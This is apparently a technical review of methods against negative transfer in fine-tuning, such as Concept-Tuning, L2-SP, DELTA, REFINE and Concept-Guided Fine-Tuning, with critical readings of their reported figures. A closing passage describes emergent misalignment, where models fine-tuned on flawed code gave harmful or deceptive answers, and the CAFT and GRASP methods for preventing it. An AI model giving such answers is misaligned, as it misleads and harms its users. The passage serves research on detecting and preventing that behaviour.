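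In these tests, with 15% of CUB, the full method reached 60.70%, compared with 55.94% for Core-tuning, 55.83% for Bi-tuning and 45.25% for plain fine-tuning. The 4.76-point lead over Core-tuning is the largest improvement that Yang and colleagues claim over earlier methods. A contrastive loss on whole images was again enough to produce most of the gain over plain fine-tuning. With 15% of Aircraft, Core-tuning scored slightly higher than the full method (50.38% against 50.05%), although Yang and colleagues write that their method consistently surpasses all previous methods at every dataset size.

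The rare-feature loss's gain over Bi-tuning shrank on Cars as the number of images increased, but grew on Aircraft. On Cars, the gain was 6.1 points with 15% of the images and 4.2 with all of them. On Aircraft, it was 1.1 points with 15% and 4.8 with all of them. Perhaps patch matching needs a certain number of examples per class before it finds useful pairs, but Yang and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

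### Other networks and tasks

The advantage also holds for networks pre-trained without labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of ResNet-50 pre-trained this way (MoCo-V2, SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL) on CUB, Cars and Aircraft, and the full method beat Bi-tuning and Core-tuning in all 12 combinations. On CUB, it averaged 82.89%, compared with 79.74% for Bi-tuning. These tests leave out COIN, which was designed specifically for networks pre-trained without labels and was the best-performing competing method on average in the main comparison.

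These results don't quite fit the explanation of the spurious-feature loss. A network pre-trained without labels can learn that heads and feeders often appear together, but not that feeders go with the label of a particular finch. We might therefore expect the loss to help it less than a network pre-trained with labels. With the full training data, however, the loss added an average of 1.0 points on CUB for the four networks pre-trained without labels and 0.16 for the one pre-trained with labels. On Cars, it added 0.4 and 0.24, respectively. The gain was larger for the network pre-trained with labels only on Aircraft (0.8 against 0.3).

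Stronger networks benefited less on CUB. These are the results for two larger networks, both pre-trained with labels:

| Network, on CUB | Plain fine-tuning | Best rival | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.01% | 82.93% | 85.02% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.26% | 83.57% | 84.12% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.3% | 89.5% | 89.78% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, pre-trained here on a larger version of ImageNet. Concept-Tuning's best rival on this model is SSF, which freezes the original network and trains only a small number of added parameters. Concept-Tuning's lead over the best rival falls from 2.09 points with ResNet-50 to 0.28 with the transformer. On Cars, it falls from about 1.2 points with both ResNets to 0.5 with the transformer. Concept-Tuning would therefore probably make less difference to the large models that engineers use in 2026. The transformer's features may have fewer weak spots,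 or there may be less room for any method to improve.

Outside classification, the gains were small. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The usual score, mean intersection over union, is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the kinds of object. On PASCAL VOC, the full method scored 77.66, compared with 76.94 for Core-tuning and 76.17 for plain fine-tuning. On ADE20k, the scores were 43.12, 42.97 and 42.42, respectively. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error, and the 0.15 lead over Core-tuning on ADE20k could easily be noise.

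DomainNet contains the same kinds of objects in six styles, such as sketches, paintings and photographs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on five styles and tested on the sixth, so the test pictures always looked different from the training pictures. Average accuracy was 46.74% with both Concept-Tuning losses, 46.32% with Bi-tuning and 45.72% with plain fine-tuning. Concept-Tuning beat plain fine-tuning by 1.0 to 1.9 points on five of the six styles, but did worse on photographs, at 66.04% against 67.00%.

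Bi-tuning and Core-tuning also did worse than plain fine-tuning on real photographs, so the contrastive loss that the methods share may be the cause. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and reshaping the features to fit drawings and paintings could damage those that already worked well for photographs. If so, the problem would be catastrophic forgetting rather than an inherited flaw.

### From 178 photographs to 132

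None of these accuracy comparisons includes a network trained from scratch, so they can't show whether negative transfer occurred. The direct evidence is the number of CUB photographs with per-example negative transfer, which fell from about 178 (3.08%) with plain fine-tuning to 159 (2.74%) with Bi-tuning and 132 (2.27%) with Concept-Tuning. An unknown number of these cases are chance disagreements.

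Compared with plain fine-tuning, Concept-Tuning reduced errors by 26% on the photographs that the network trained from scratch got right, and by 33% on the rest. A method that specifically repaired damage from pre-training should have produced the larger reduction on the first group.

The comparison with Bi-tuning is more favorable to Concept-Tuning, with reductions of 17% and 11%. Yang and colleagues' account predicts a difference in this direction, but the 17% is only about 27 photographs. The photographs that a network trained from scratch gets right are probably also easier than average, so a general improvement might correct them first.

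Yang and colleagues also retested the blurred picture of a bird with only its neck and tail visible. Concept-Tuning named the species correctly, while plain fine-tuning and Bi-tuning still failed. In heat maps of another picture, Concept-Tuning responded to the bird, while the other two methods responded to a reflection in the water. Both results are encouraging, but a more accurate network will get some additional pictures right for many possible reasons. Yang and colleagues report no such retest for the photograph with the bird feeder, their main example of a spurious feature.

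### What would show that the flaws were repaired?

Higher accuracy on CUB doesn't show that a network relies less on spurious features, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. If gulls usually appear over water in both sets, a network could raise its average test accuracy by relying more on the water.

The most informative control would be to apply the two losses to a network with random initial weights. This network would have no pre-training to repair, so any improvement would have to come from something else. If the losses removed a similar share of its errors, Concept-Tuning would be a good way to train classifiers in general, which is not what its designers claim. The test would be imperfect because a strong feature can also keep a weak one from being learned in a network trained from scratch.

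A more precise test would plant the flaws deliberately. Someone could repeat Salman and colleagues' yellow-square experiment with and without the spurious-feature loss, then check whether the loss reduces the extra sensitivity to the square. For rare features, they could train one network on ImageNet's separate bird classes and another on a single "bird" class. The second network would be unlikely to develop a throat feature, because it wouldn't have to tell bird species apart. If the rare-feature loss works as described, it should help the second network more and narrow the gap between them.

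A fair comparison would also control for the extra training on crops by giving the rival methods the same number of crops, placed at random.

Yang and colleagues did not test Concept-Tuning on the standard benchmarks for spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds or the CelebA hair-colour task. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues' work on these problems but distinguish it from their own because it concerns correlations in the target data. The distinction is fair, and a good score on Waterbirds would not prove that a method removes correlations inherited from ImageNet. But the test would at least show whether the spurious-feature loss makes a network rely less on backgrounds, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

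### Replications and later comparisons

Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication of these results and no later benchmark that includes Concept-Tuning. A paper about another method could still contain either, but few papers cite Yang and colleagues' work. A university publication record from early 2026 lists four citations in Scopus. A replication should be feasible, since Yang's home page has a code link next to the paper.

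The abstract of Yang's doctoral thesis, *Editing Pre-trained Vision Models for Multi-granularity Adaptation* (2025), repeats the claim that Concept-Tuning consistently outperforms state-of-the-art methods, but mentions no new test of it. The original results on ISIC, CIFAR-100 and the smallest version of Aircraft already show that this claim is too strong.

*Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) compares its method with linear probing, LoRA and other ways of adapting a network on transfers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not with Concept-Tuning. It also includes a network trained without transfer, a baseline missing from Concept-Tuning's accuracy results.

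## Can fine-tuning be made no worse than training from scratch?

Fine-tuning can nearly be made no worse than training from scratch in average accuracy. A method called REFINE trains a new network alongside the frozen pre-trained one, and in most of its tests the combination was at least as accurate as a network trained from scratch. Penalties that keep a model near its pre-trained weights don't prevent negative transfer, because they preserve harmful features as well as useful ones. A classifier that is no worse on average may still misidentify particular kinds of images, such as birds at feeders.

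Another simple safeguard is to train both models and keep the one that does better on held-out photographs. This requires a second training run and may pick the worse model when the two are close. It also can't beat the better of the two models, which REFINE sometimes does.

### Holding on to the pre-trained weights

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can destroy useful features, so several methods limit how far a model can move from its starting point. L2-SP, a penalty from 2018, is the most direct. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, but L2-SP pulls the pre-trained weights back towards their starting values:

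Ω(w) = (λ/2) ‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (α/2) ‖w_N‖².

Here w_S stands for the weights of the pre-trained layers, w_S⁰ for their values before fine-tuning, and w_N for the weights of the new output layer, which get ordinary weight decay. The constants λ and α set the strength of each part.

In the two-feature classifier for beaks and feeders, ordinary weight decay would slowly shrink the feeder weight, but L2-SP prevents this. If a few target photographs contradict the feeder weight, L2-SP also limits how far they correct it.

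DELTA (2019) constrains the network's features instead of its weights. For each training photograph x, it compares every channel's feature map FMⱼ in the fine-tuned network with the same map in the pre-trained one:

γ Σⱼ Dⱼ ‖FMⱼ(w, x) − FMⱼ(w⁰, x)‖².

The weight Dⱼ is larger for channels that matter more on that photograph. The program switches off each channel j of the pre-trained network in turn, measures how much the classification loss rises, and applies a softmax to the rises. If the loss rises by 2 without the wing channel, 1 without the feeder channel and 0 without the throat channel, the three weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

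This lets a faint throat channel develop fairly freely, which should help with rare features. DELTA also constrains a feeder channel less if it causes errors on the target photographs, because switching that channel off lowers the loss. But if feeders happen to predict species in the target data, DELTA helps preserve the feeder channel. And if no target photograph shows a feeder, the channel is inactive in both networks, so the penalty has no effect on it.

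LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model, constrains fine-tuning in a different way. It adds (α/r)BA to each selected weight matrix, where B and A are thin matrices that restrict the change to r independent directions. Nair and Tao describe the resulting departure from the pre-trained weights as strictly bounded by (α/r)‖B‖‖A‖, but this limit isn't fixed, because B and A can grow during training. The restriction also lowered accuracy on Gemma-2B, the largest model they tested, where LoRA got 22.1% of the OrcaMath problems right and full fine-tuning got 24.2%.

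### Shrinking the weakest components

In *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that L2-SP and DELTA address forgetting but can make negative transfer worse. Their remedy, batch spectral shrinkage, suppresses part of what the network computes.

A batch of b photographs gives a matrix F with one column of channel values for each photograph. Singular value decomposition splits F into components, each a fixed mixture of channels whose strength varies from photograph to photograph. The singular value σ measures a component's overall strength in the batch. The penalty is

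L_bss(F) = η Σᵢ σ₋ᵢ², for i = 1 to k,

where σ₋ᵢ is the i-th smallest singular value. In their experiments, they used batches of 48, set η to 0.001 and penalised only the smallest value (k = 1).

The idea came from fine-tuning an ImageNet network on indoor scenes. In the last layers, only the strongest components of the weight matrices kept roughly their original direction. When the researchers fine-tuned on more images, the small singular values of the features shrank even without a penalty on them. They inferred that the weak components don't transfer well, so deliberately shrinking them should help when images are scarce.

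This could suppress a rare feature that the task needs. Take two photographs of different species with the same wing pattern and different throats:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wing channel | 1 | 1 |
| Throat channel | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The singular values are √2 ≈ 1.41 for the wing and √0.02 ≈ 0.14 for the throat. The penalty therefore acts on the throat, the only difference between the two species.

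The penalty is weak, though. It pushes each throat value towards zero with a gradient of 0.0002. If the classifier is undecided between the two species and gives the throat a weight of 1, the classification loss pushes the other way with a gradient of 0.25. The penalty therefore won't suppress the throat feature while fitting the training photographs still depends on it. The risk is greater when stronger features already fit the photographs, because little classification error remains to oppose the penalty. In a real batch, the weakest component is also a mixture of many channels and may be mostly noise.

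In two tests on dog breeds, Chen, Wang and colleagues deleted the weakest components or penalised more than one. Both changes helped when there were few training images but could lower accuracy when there were plenty. They didn't track individual features, but the weak components probably contain some useful information that a network can use once it has enough examples.

Average accuracy mostly improved:

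| Training images | Method | CUB | Cars | Aircraft | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Weight decay | 45.25% | 36.77% | 39.57% | 81.05% |
| 15% | L2-SP | 45.08% | 36.10% | 39.27% | 81.41% |
| 15% | DELTA | 46.83% | 39.37% | 42.16% | 81.46% |
| 15% | Weight decay and shrinkage | 47.74% | 40.57% | 40.41% | 81.86% |
| 15% | DELTA and shrinkage | 49.77% | 41.92% | 43.79% | 81.93% |
| 100% | Weight decay | 78.01% | 87.20% | 81.13% | 86.89% |
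| 100% | L2-SP | 78.44% | 86.58% | 80.98% | 86.72% |
| 100% | DELTA | 78.63% | 86.32% | 80.44% | 86.01% |
| 100% | Weight decay and shrinkage | 78.85% | 87.63% | 81.48% | 87.18% |
| 100% | DELTA and shrinkage | 79.02% | 86.32% | 80.85% | 86.54% |

With 15% of the images, L2-SP helped slightly on dogs, which ImageNet covers in detail, and hurt slightly on the other three. DELTA helped on all four with few images but hurt on three with the full data. Shrinkage helped most on CUB and Cars, where small details matter, so it doesn't seem to have damaged the features those tasks need very much.

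(Yang and colleagues' figures for plain fine-tuning on CUB, Cars and Aircraft match the weight-decay figures here to the second decimal, so they probably reused them. Part of Concept-Tuning's lead over plain fine-tuning could then come from other differences in training.)

None of these results shows that negative transfer occurred. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* (2019) objected that the paper's main evidence for negative transfer showed only that L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay. The objection is sound, since the comparisons don't include a network trained from scratch. Another reviewer asked why one shouldn't just re-initialise the last layers if those are the ones that transfer badly.

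It is also unclear whether the smallest singular values need special treatment. *Feature Transformation Ensemble Model with Batch Spectral Regularization for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) penalised every singular value during pre-training. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared feature values, so this penalty just keeps the features small. Accuracy averaged 70.76% across crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with 5 to 50 training pictures per class, compared with 67.23% for a plain fine-tuning baseline taken from an earlier paper.

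### How these penalties fare in 2026

L2-SP now does barely better than no constraint at all. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, fine-tuned a version of CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on four shifted test sets, which include sketches and unusually difficult photographs:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.33% | 59.46% |
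| Plain fine-tuning | 82.83% | 57.08% |
| L2-SP | 82.87% | 57.34% |
| Self-distillation from the original CLIP | 82.07% | 59.55% |
| Model Stock (averages weights) | 84.07% | 62.40% |
| CaRot (uses a moving teacher) | 83.16% | 64.03% |
| TRACER | 82.76% | 65.46% |

The comparison leaves out DELTA and batch spectral shrinkage, so it doesn't show how those would do on such a model.

In self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as a teacher, and a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the teacher's. Using the original CLIP as the teacher makes it harder for the model to learn the new task. Many methods therefore use a moving average of the model's recent weights as the teacher, but this teacher becomes almost identical to the model and stops constraining it. TRACER's teacher averages the weights from all of training, emphasizing the beginning and the end, so it never drifts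 far from the original CLIP.

TRACER's advantage depends on the network. On a different group of shifted sets, it scored 75.32% with the largest version of CLIP, compared with 74.13% for CaRot. With a ResNet-50, the two were practically equal (42.73% and 42.71%).

The paper also gives an exact solution for L2-SP in a linear model, which suggests a problem for rare features. Suppose that wing values of ±1 and throat values of ±0.1 vary independently over 100 target photographs. The squared values add up to 100 for the wing and 1 for the throat. For a feature with a sum of s, the solution moves its weight a fraction

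s / (s + λ)

of the way from the pre-trained value to the value that fits the target data best. If λ is 10, the wing weight moves 91% of the way and the throat weight only 9%. So L2-SP holds the faintest features most tightly. Self-distillation from the original model moves both weights by the same fraction.

If a spurious feature never appears in the target photographs, s is 0, so its weight stays at the pre-trained value with either penalty or none. The paper describes L2-SP as blending old and new weights in every direction, but its formula leaves the weights unchanged in directions where s is 0. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues designed TRACER to preserve these directions, assuming that what CLIP learned there is worth keeping.

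That assumption held in their test with coloured digits. They trained a small model to recognise grey digits, then fine-tuned it on a task in which colour almost always gave the answer. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. By the paper's measure, the model lost 13.6% of its original performance with L2 regularisation towards the starting weights, and 0.1% with self-distillation using a moving teacher.

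But in that case the pre-trained features were sound, and the fine-tuning data introduced the spurious correlation. If the pre-trained model is flawed, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it could preserve the flaw. TRACER kept the features in every layer of CLIP over 97% similar to the originals, which is reassuring only if the originals were good.

### Adding a second encoder

REFINE, short for residual feature integration, avoids having to decide which pre-trained features to keep. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, which Xu, Nakada and colleagues first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes these steps:

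1. Run each photograph x through the frozen pre-trained network and take the features f_rep(x) from its second-to-last layer.
2. Run the same photograph through a new network, or encoder, which gives further features h(x).
3. Join the two sets of features and feed them to a new output layer.
4. Train only the new encoder and the output layer on the target data.

For the bird classifier, the ImageNet network would supply wing and body features, and the new encoder could learn throat features from the pixels. If the ImageNet features were useless, the output layer could use only the new encoder's features.

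The main theorem covers a simplified version that predicts a number instead of a class:

g(x) = u h(x) + v · f_rep(x).

Let f* be the true function that the model should learn, with values between −1 and 1. The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the expected squared error beyond what noise in the labels makes unavoidable:

excess risk ≤ C { (ρ^(2d/(2β+d)) log n + ρ*² ρ^(−4β/(2β+d))) n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p log n / n }.

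The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of labelled target examples, and d is the number of input dimensions.
- p is the number of pre-trained features.
- ρ* is the size of the residual, the part of f* that the best linear probe on the frozen features misses.
- β is the smoothness of that residual.
- ρ is a setting that determines the size of the new encoder.
- C is a constant that depends on β and d.

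### What does the bound promise?

The exponents become simple when β is 2.5 and d is 5:

C { (ρ log n + ρ*²/ρ) / √n + p log n / n }.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the standard rate for training from scratch is 1/√n, which is 0.01 with 10,000 examples. If the frozen features don't help and ρ and ρ* are both 1, the first part of the bound is about 0.10. If the features leave only a small residual and ρ and ρ* are both 0.1, it falls to about 0.01.

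The last term comes from learning the output weights from noisy labels, and it doesn't depend on how good the features are. With 512 features, and so 512 weights, it is 512 × 9.21 / 10,000 ≈ 0.47. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of at most 1, so a bound of 0.47 before constants is weak.

The term shrinks faster than 1/√n as data grow, but it doesn't fall below 1/√n until about 88 million examples, or about 262,000 if the from-scratch rate is also multiplied by log n. The guarantee therefore describes how fast the error falls as examples increase and the number of features stays fixed. It doesn't ensure that REFINE will match training from scratch on a particular small dataset.

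The bound is uninformative for the CIFAR experiments in the same paper. The pre-trained convolutional network has 2,560 features and the target set has 4,000 images, so the last term alone is about 5.3. The actual error may be far below the bound, but the evidence for REFINE on such datasets has to come from the experiments.

Three corollaries follow from the analysis. If an engineer fixes ρ in advance, the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as

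n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n,

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of features, the first term eventually dominates, and it is the best possible rate for training from scratch on functions of that smoothness.

If the engineer instead sets ρ close to ρ*, the first term is multiplied by ρ*^(2d/(2β+d)). Good pre-trained features then make the task easier, and the bound approaches p/n, the rate for fitting only the output layer. But ρ* is unknown beforehand, so the engineer would have to try several encoder sizes on validation data.

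The last corollary gives an explicit guarantee against negative transfer. It covers all target functions within a given distance of some linear combination of the frozen features. REFINE's worst-case excess risk over these functions is no higher than that of a from-scratch network or a linear probe, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. A from-scratch network may still do better on an individual task, because the guarantee only compares worst cases.

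### How smooth must the task be?

All of this requires the residual to be smooth. When β is 2.5, the residual must have first and second derivatives, and the second derivatives can't change too abruptly between nearby inputs. The size ρ* depends on the magnitude of these derivatives as well as the magnitude of the residual itself.

A small error can therefore have a large ρ*. A residual of 0.01 sin(100x) is never more than 0.01 from zero, but its second derivative reaches 100, so ρ* is at least 100. Frozen features could be accurate on nearly every photograph and still leave a residual that counts as difficult because it varies rapidly with the pixels.

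Real classification fits the smoothness assumption poorly, because a correct species label jumps from one value to another. A CIFAR image also has 3,072 input dimensions, and at a smoothness of 2.5 the from-scratch rate for 10,000 images would be 0.985, which is hardly any learning. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways, but the theorem doesn't use that.

The proof also assumes that training finds the encoder and output weights with the lowest possible training error, but gradient descent may not find them. If the frozen wing features already fit most of the training photographs, gradient starvation could keep the new encoder from learning a good throat feature.

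### REFINE's results

Xu and colleagues tested REFINE on small networks and small datasets. Most of the image experiments used 10,000 source images and 4,000 target images. Here an adapter is a small trainable network on top of the frozen features. The first results are for ordinary differences between source and target, with object pictures, drawings, handwritten digits and product reviews:

| Source → target | From scratch | Linear probe | Adapter | LoRA | REFINE |
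|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 38.2% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 53.4% |
| Clipart → sketches | 18.9% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| USPS → MNIST digits | 62.1% | 67.0% | 61.9% | 64.8% | 70.0% |
| Book → kitchen reviews | 71.7% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
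| DVD → electronics reviews | 68.5% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 70.3% |

REFINE had the best average accuracy in six of the seven transfers, beating the best of the other models by 0.3 to 3 points. In the seventh, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it was 2.2 points less accurate than training from scratch, which is the negative transfer it is supposed to prevent.

They then deliberately damaged the pre-training data while keeping the target task, CIFAR-10, the same. For label noise, they gave a share of the source images wrong labels. For semantic perturbation, they swapped half of the labels within pairs of related classes and added noise to the images. For class imbalance, they used between 100 and 3,500 source images per class.

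| Damage to the source data | From scratch | Linear probe | Adapter | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% label noise | 56.1% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| 80% label noise | 56.6% | 19.5% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| Semantic perturbation | 56.5% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Class imbalance | 56.4% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

The result for 80% label noise demonstrates the idea best. The pre-trained features were nearly worthless, and the methods that depended on them collapsed, but REFINE matched the from-scratch network almost exactly. With 40% noise, the features were good and REFINE kept their benefit.

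The results with transformers were less consistent. On CIFAR-100 with semantic perturbation, REFINE scored lower than training from scratch (14.9% against 16.2%). On CIFAR-10 with class imbalance, REFINE scored higher than training from scratch (47.8% against 45.4%), but LoRA scored higher than both, at 49.0%.

The researchers did not apply these kinds of damage to the review datasets. On tabular data, such as income and credit records, they compared REFINE only with training on the target data alone and training on the merged source and target data. When they flipped 80% of the source labels, merging lowered accuracy on the income data from 80.8% to 61.5%, while REFINE scored 80.5%. REFINE scored slightly below the target-only model on three of the four tables and above it on the fourth.

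Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the gains. REFINE trained far more weights than the adapter on the review datasets, but making the adapter up to 500 times larger on the electronics reviews left it at 65% to 66%, still below training from scratch.

A test on cells from a human lymph node comes closest to testing a rare feature, because scGPT, the pre-trained model of gene activity, had never received cells' positions in the tissue. With 1,000 labelled cells, linear probing and adapters on scGPT's features had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.24 to 0.29. A network trained from scratch with the positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE with a new encoder for the positions scored about 0.52. The low scores for probing and adapters are unsurprising because they used only scGPT's features, but the test does show that a new encoder can supply information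 missing from pre-training.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't compare REFINE with full fine-tuning, which most engineers would try first. The results therefore show that REFINE is usually safer than methods that freeze most of the network, but not that it is safer or more accurate than full fine-tuning.

### An average can still hide the feeder

REFINE's guarantee applies to the average error on photographs like those in the target data. A classifier can therefore satisfy it while relying on an inherited spurious feature that doesn't increase this error.

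Suppose the frozen channel computes beak + 3 × feeder and the new encoder has learned beak shape alone. If no target photograph shows a feeder, the two signals are identical on the target data, so any mixture with positive weights classifies it perfectly. Suppose training gives each signal a weight of 0.5. A thin-beaked bird at a feeder scores 2 on the frozen channel and −1 on the new encoder, so its combined score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 and it is misclassified. A network trained from scratch on beak shape gives it −1 and classifies it correctly. Both networks have zero average error on the target data, so the guarantee holds even though the bird at the feeder is a case of per-example negative transfer.

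REFINE does have an advantage over linear probing if some target photographs reveal the flaw. When feeders appear at random in the training photographs, the frozen channel causes errors, and the output layer can shift its weight to the new encoder, which a linear probe lacks.

Even within the target data, average accuracy can improve without every class benefiting. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, REFINE's average accuracy was 4.7 points higher than the from-scratch network's, but its accuracy on the worst class was 26.0%, compared with 26.8% from scratch. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the worst class may have gained nothing.

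None of REFINE's experiments measured reliance on a particular spurious feature. Salman and colleagues' yellow-square experiment would also be a good test of this, with their network trained on the altered ImageNet as the frozen half of REFINE.

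## Can a harmful feature be identified and suppressed during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can suppress a harmful feature, but the right method depends on whether the model learned to rely on it during pre-training or during fine-tuning. A bird classifier, for example, may rely on feeders because of its pre-training or because one species always appears at a feeder in the fine-tuning photographs. Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning reduces the reliance on backgrounds that image classifiers inherit from pre-training. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning and GRASP keep language models from learning new associations from the fine-tuning data, but they would probably leave inherited ones in place.

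### From the background to the bird

Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning (CFT) trains an image classifier to base its predictions on named parts of the object. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, describe these steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) lists attributes that distinguish each class, such as wings and a long beak for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, looks for each attribute in 30 images of the class. CFT drops attributes that turn up in fewer than 15% of them.
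3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining attributes in each training image. Together, the outlines form a mask.
4. The program computes a relevance map. It starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs, until every patch has a value Φ between 0 and 1.
5. Training raises the relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside.

The loss is

L = 0.8 (0.5 L_parts + 1.2 L_background) + 0.2 L_class,

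where L_parts is the average of −log Φ over the patches inside the mask and L_background is the average of −log(1 − Φ) over the rest. If a wing patch has a relevance of 0.2 and a feeder patch has 0.9, they contribute 1.61 and 2.30 to their averages. Swapping the two values would reduce the contributions to 0.11 and 0.22.

L_class is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and its own most likely class. It keeps the predictions stable while the maps change. Without it, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from the original network's 81.53% to 79.82%. Using the correct labels in place of the most likely class gave almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but smaller gains on unusual photographs.

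Elisha and colleagues applied CFT to four networks already trained on ImageNet, using only 1,500 images (three from each of 500 classes). The networks kept the same 1,000 classes, so the experiments show a repair on the original task but leave open whether CFT would help a bird classifier adapted from ImageNet.

### How much does CFT help?

The *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* project page reports that the accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, rose from 13.26% to 27.76% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet models tend to get wrong. Accuracy also rose from 33.26% to 54.28% on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and from 30.26% to 48.47% on ImageNet-R, which has art and cartoons.

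But the paper's ablations show much smaller gains for the same network:

| Test set | Original | CFT | CFT without L_background | CFT without L_parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.53% | 82.57% | 82.50% | 81.26% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.09% | 24.11% | 19.14% | 24.10% |
| ObjectNet | 35.12% | 42.29% | 41.70% | 42.14% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81% | 36.34% | 35.13% | 34.37% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.47% | 36.28% | 36.26% | 35.22% |
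| Objects in new positions | 33.36% | 38.60% | 34.93% | 38.55% |

Elisha and colleagues report a gain of 18 points on ImageNet-R in their main results but under 3 in their ablations, and they don't explain the difference. In the main results, the four networks' ImageNet-A scores after CFT are also oddly close, all between 27.7% and 27.9%. The same networks are up to 6 points apart on ordinary ImageNet and, in a separate breakdown by class, up to 10 points apart on ImageNet-A. The smaller gains therefore seem the safer estimate.

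CFT's lead over similar methods is also small. Elisha and colleagues compared it with GradMask, RRR, RRDA and RobustViT, which also steer a classifier towards the object. On artificial images with rotated objects, ViT-B's score rose from 40.26% to 52.15% with CFT and to 51.69% with RobustViT, which uses a mask of the whole object. For objects in new positions, the scores were 39.15% and 39.02% respectively. CFT with whole-object masks achieved about four-fifths of its usual gain on ImageNet-A and nine-tenths on ObjectNet. So most of the benefit on unusual photographs comes from ignoring the background, though CFT's usual masks of object parts did better on ordinary ImageNet (82.57% against 80.25%).

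The best evidence that CFT reduces reliance on backgrounds in general comes from the 500 classes it left out of training. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for these classes and by 7.3 points for the others. A fine-tuned classifier may inherit reliance on a misleading feature that the target photographs don't show. If none of them shows a feeder, for example, L_background can't reduce reliance on feeders directly, but a classifier that has learned to ignore backgrounds in general might ignore feeders too.

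### When the list of parts is wrong

Mistakes in the attribute list reduced CFT's gains without eliminating them. According to the supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ViT-B scored 27.92% on ImageNet-A with the standard filter and 26.01% with no filter. A much stricter filter, which left 694 attributes instead of 1,852, lowered the score to 24.59%, and a looser one, which left 2,435, lowered it to 25.13%. The looser filter unexpectedly did worse than no filter, so the quality of the list may not fully explain these differences.

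Some attributes, such as a lion's "aggressive behaviour", are impossible to outline. GroundedSAM also misses parts more often when they cover less than 2% of the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is a square about 32 pixels wide, and a bird's throat could easily be smaller. Elisha and colleagues expect little effect on accuracy because the other parts cover enough of the object. That is reasonable for most ImageNet classes, but not for two species that differ only in their throats. If the mask misses the throat, CFT would treat it as background and train the classifier to ignore the only feature that distinguishes the two species.

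CFT would also strengthen a spurious feature if the language model listed it. Elisha and colleagues accept some context as useful, such as a branch for a lorikeet or water for a duck, and a language model could just as reasonably list a feeder for a finch. They warn that the lists may be poor in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where they recommend lists written by experts.

### Blanking out a concept in a language model

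In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models probably had some representation of a malicious character from pre-training, and fine-tuning trained them to use it in ordinary answers.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) the same year to prevent this. A language model passes a list of numbers, h, from layer to layer, and a concept often corresponds to a direction v in the space of such lists. CAFT removes that direction during fine-tuning:

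h′ = h − (v · h) v,

where v has length 1. The model can't reduce its training error by using the concept, so it has no reason to start relying on it.

The first step is to find v. One version of CAFT uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both require labels identifying which directions represent the unwanted concept.

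The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0.5% with the PCA version, but only to 2.4% with the SAE version.

### GRASP looks for the strongest change

Labels are hard to get when no one expects the side effect, as with emergent misalignment. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the harmful direction in the weight changes. Their method is called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns).

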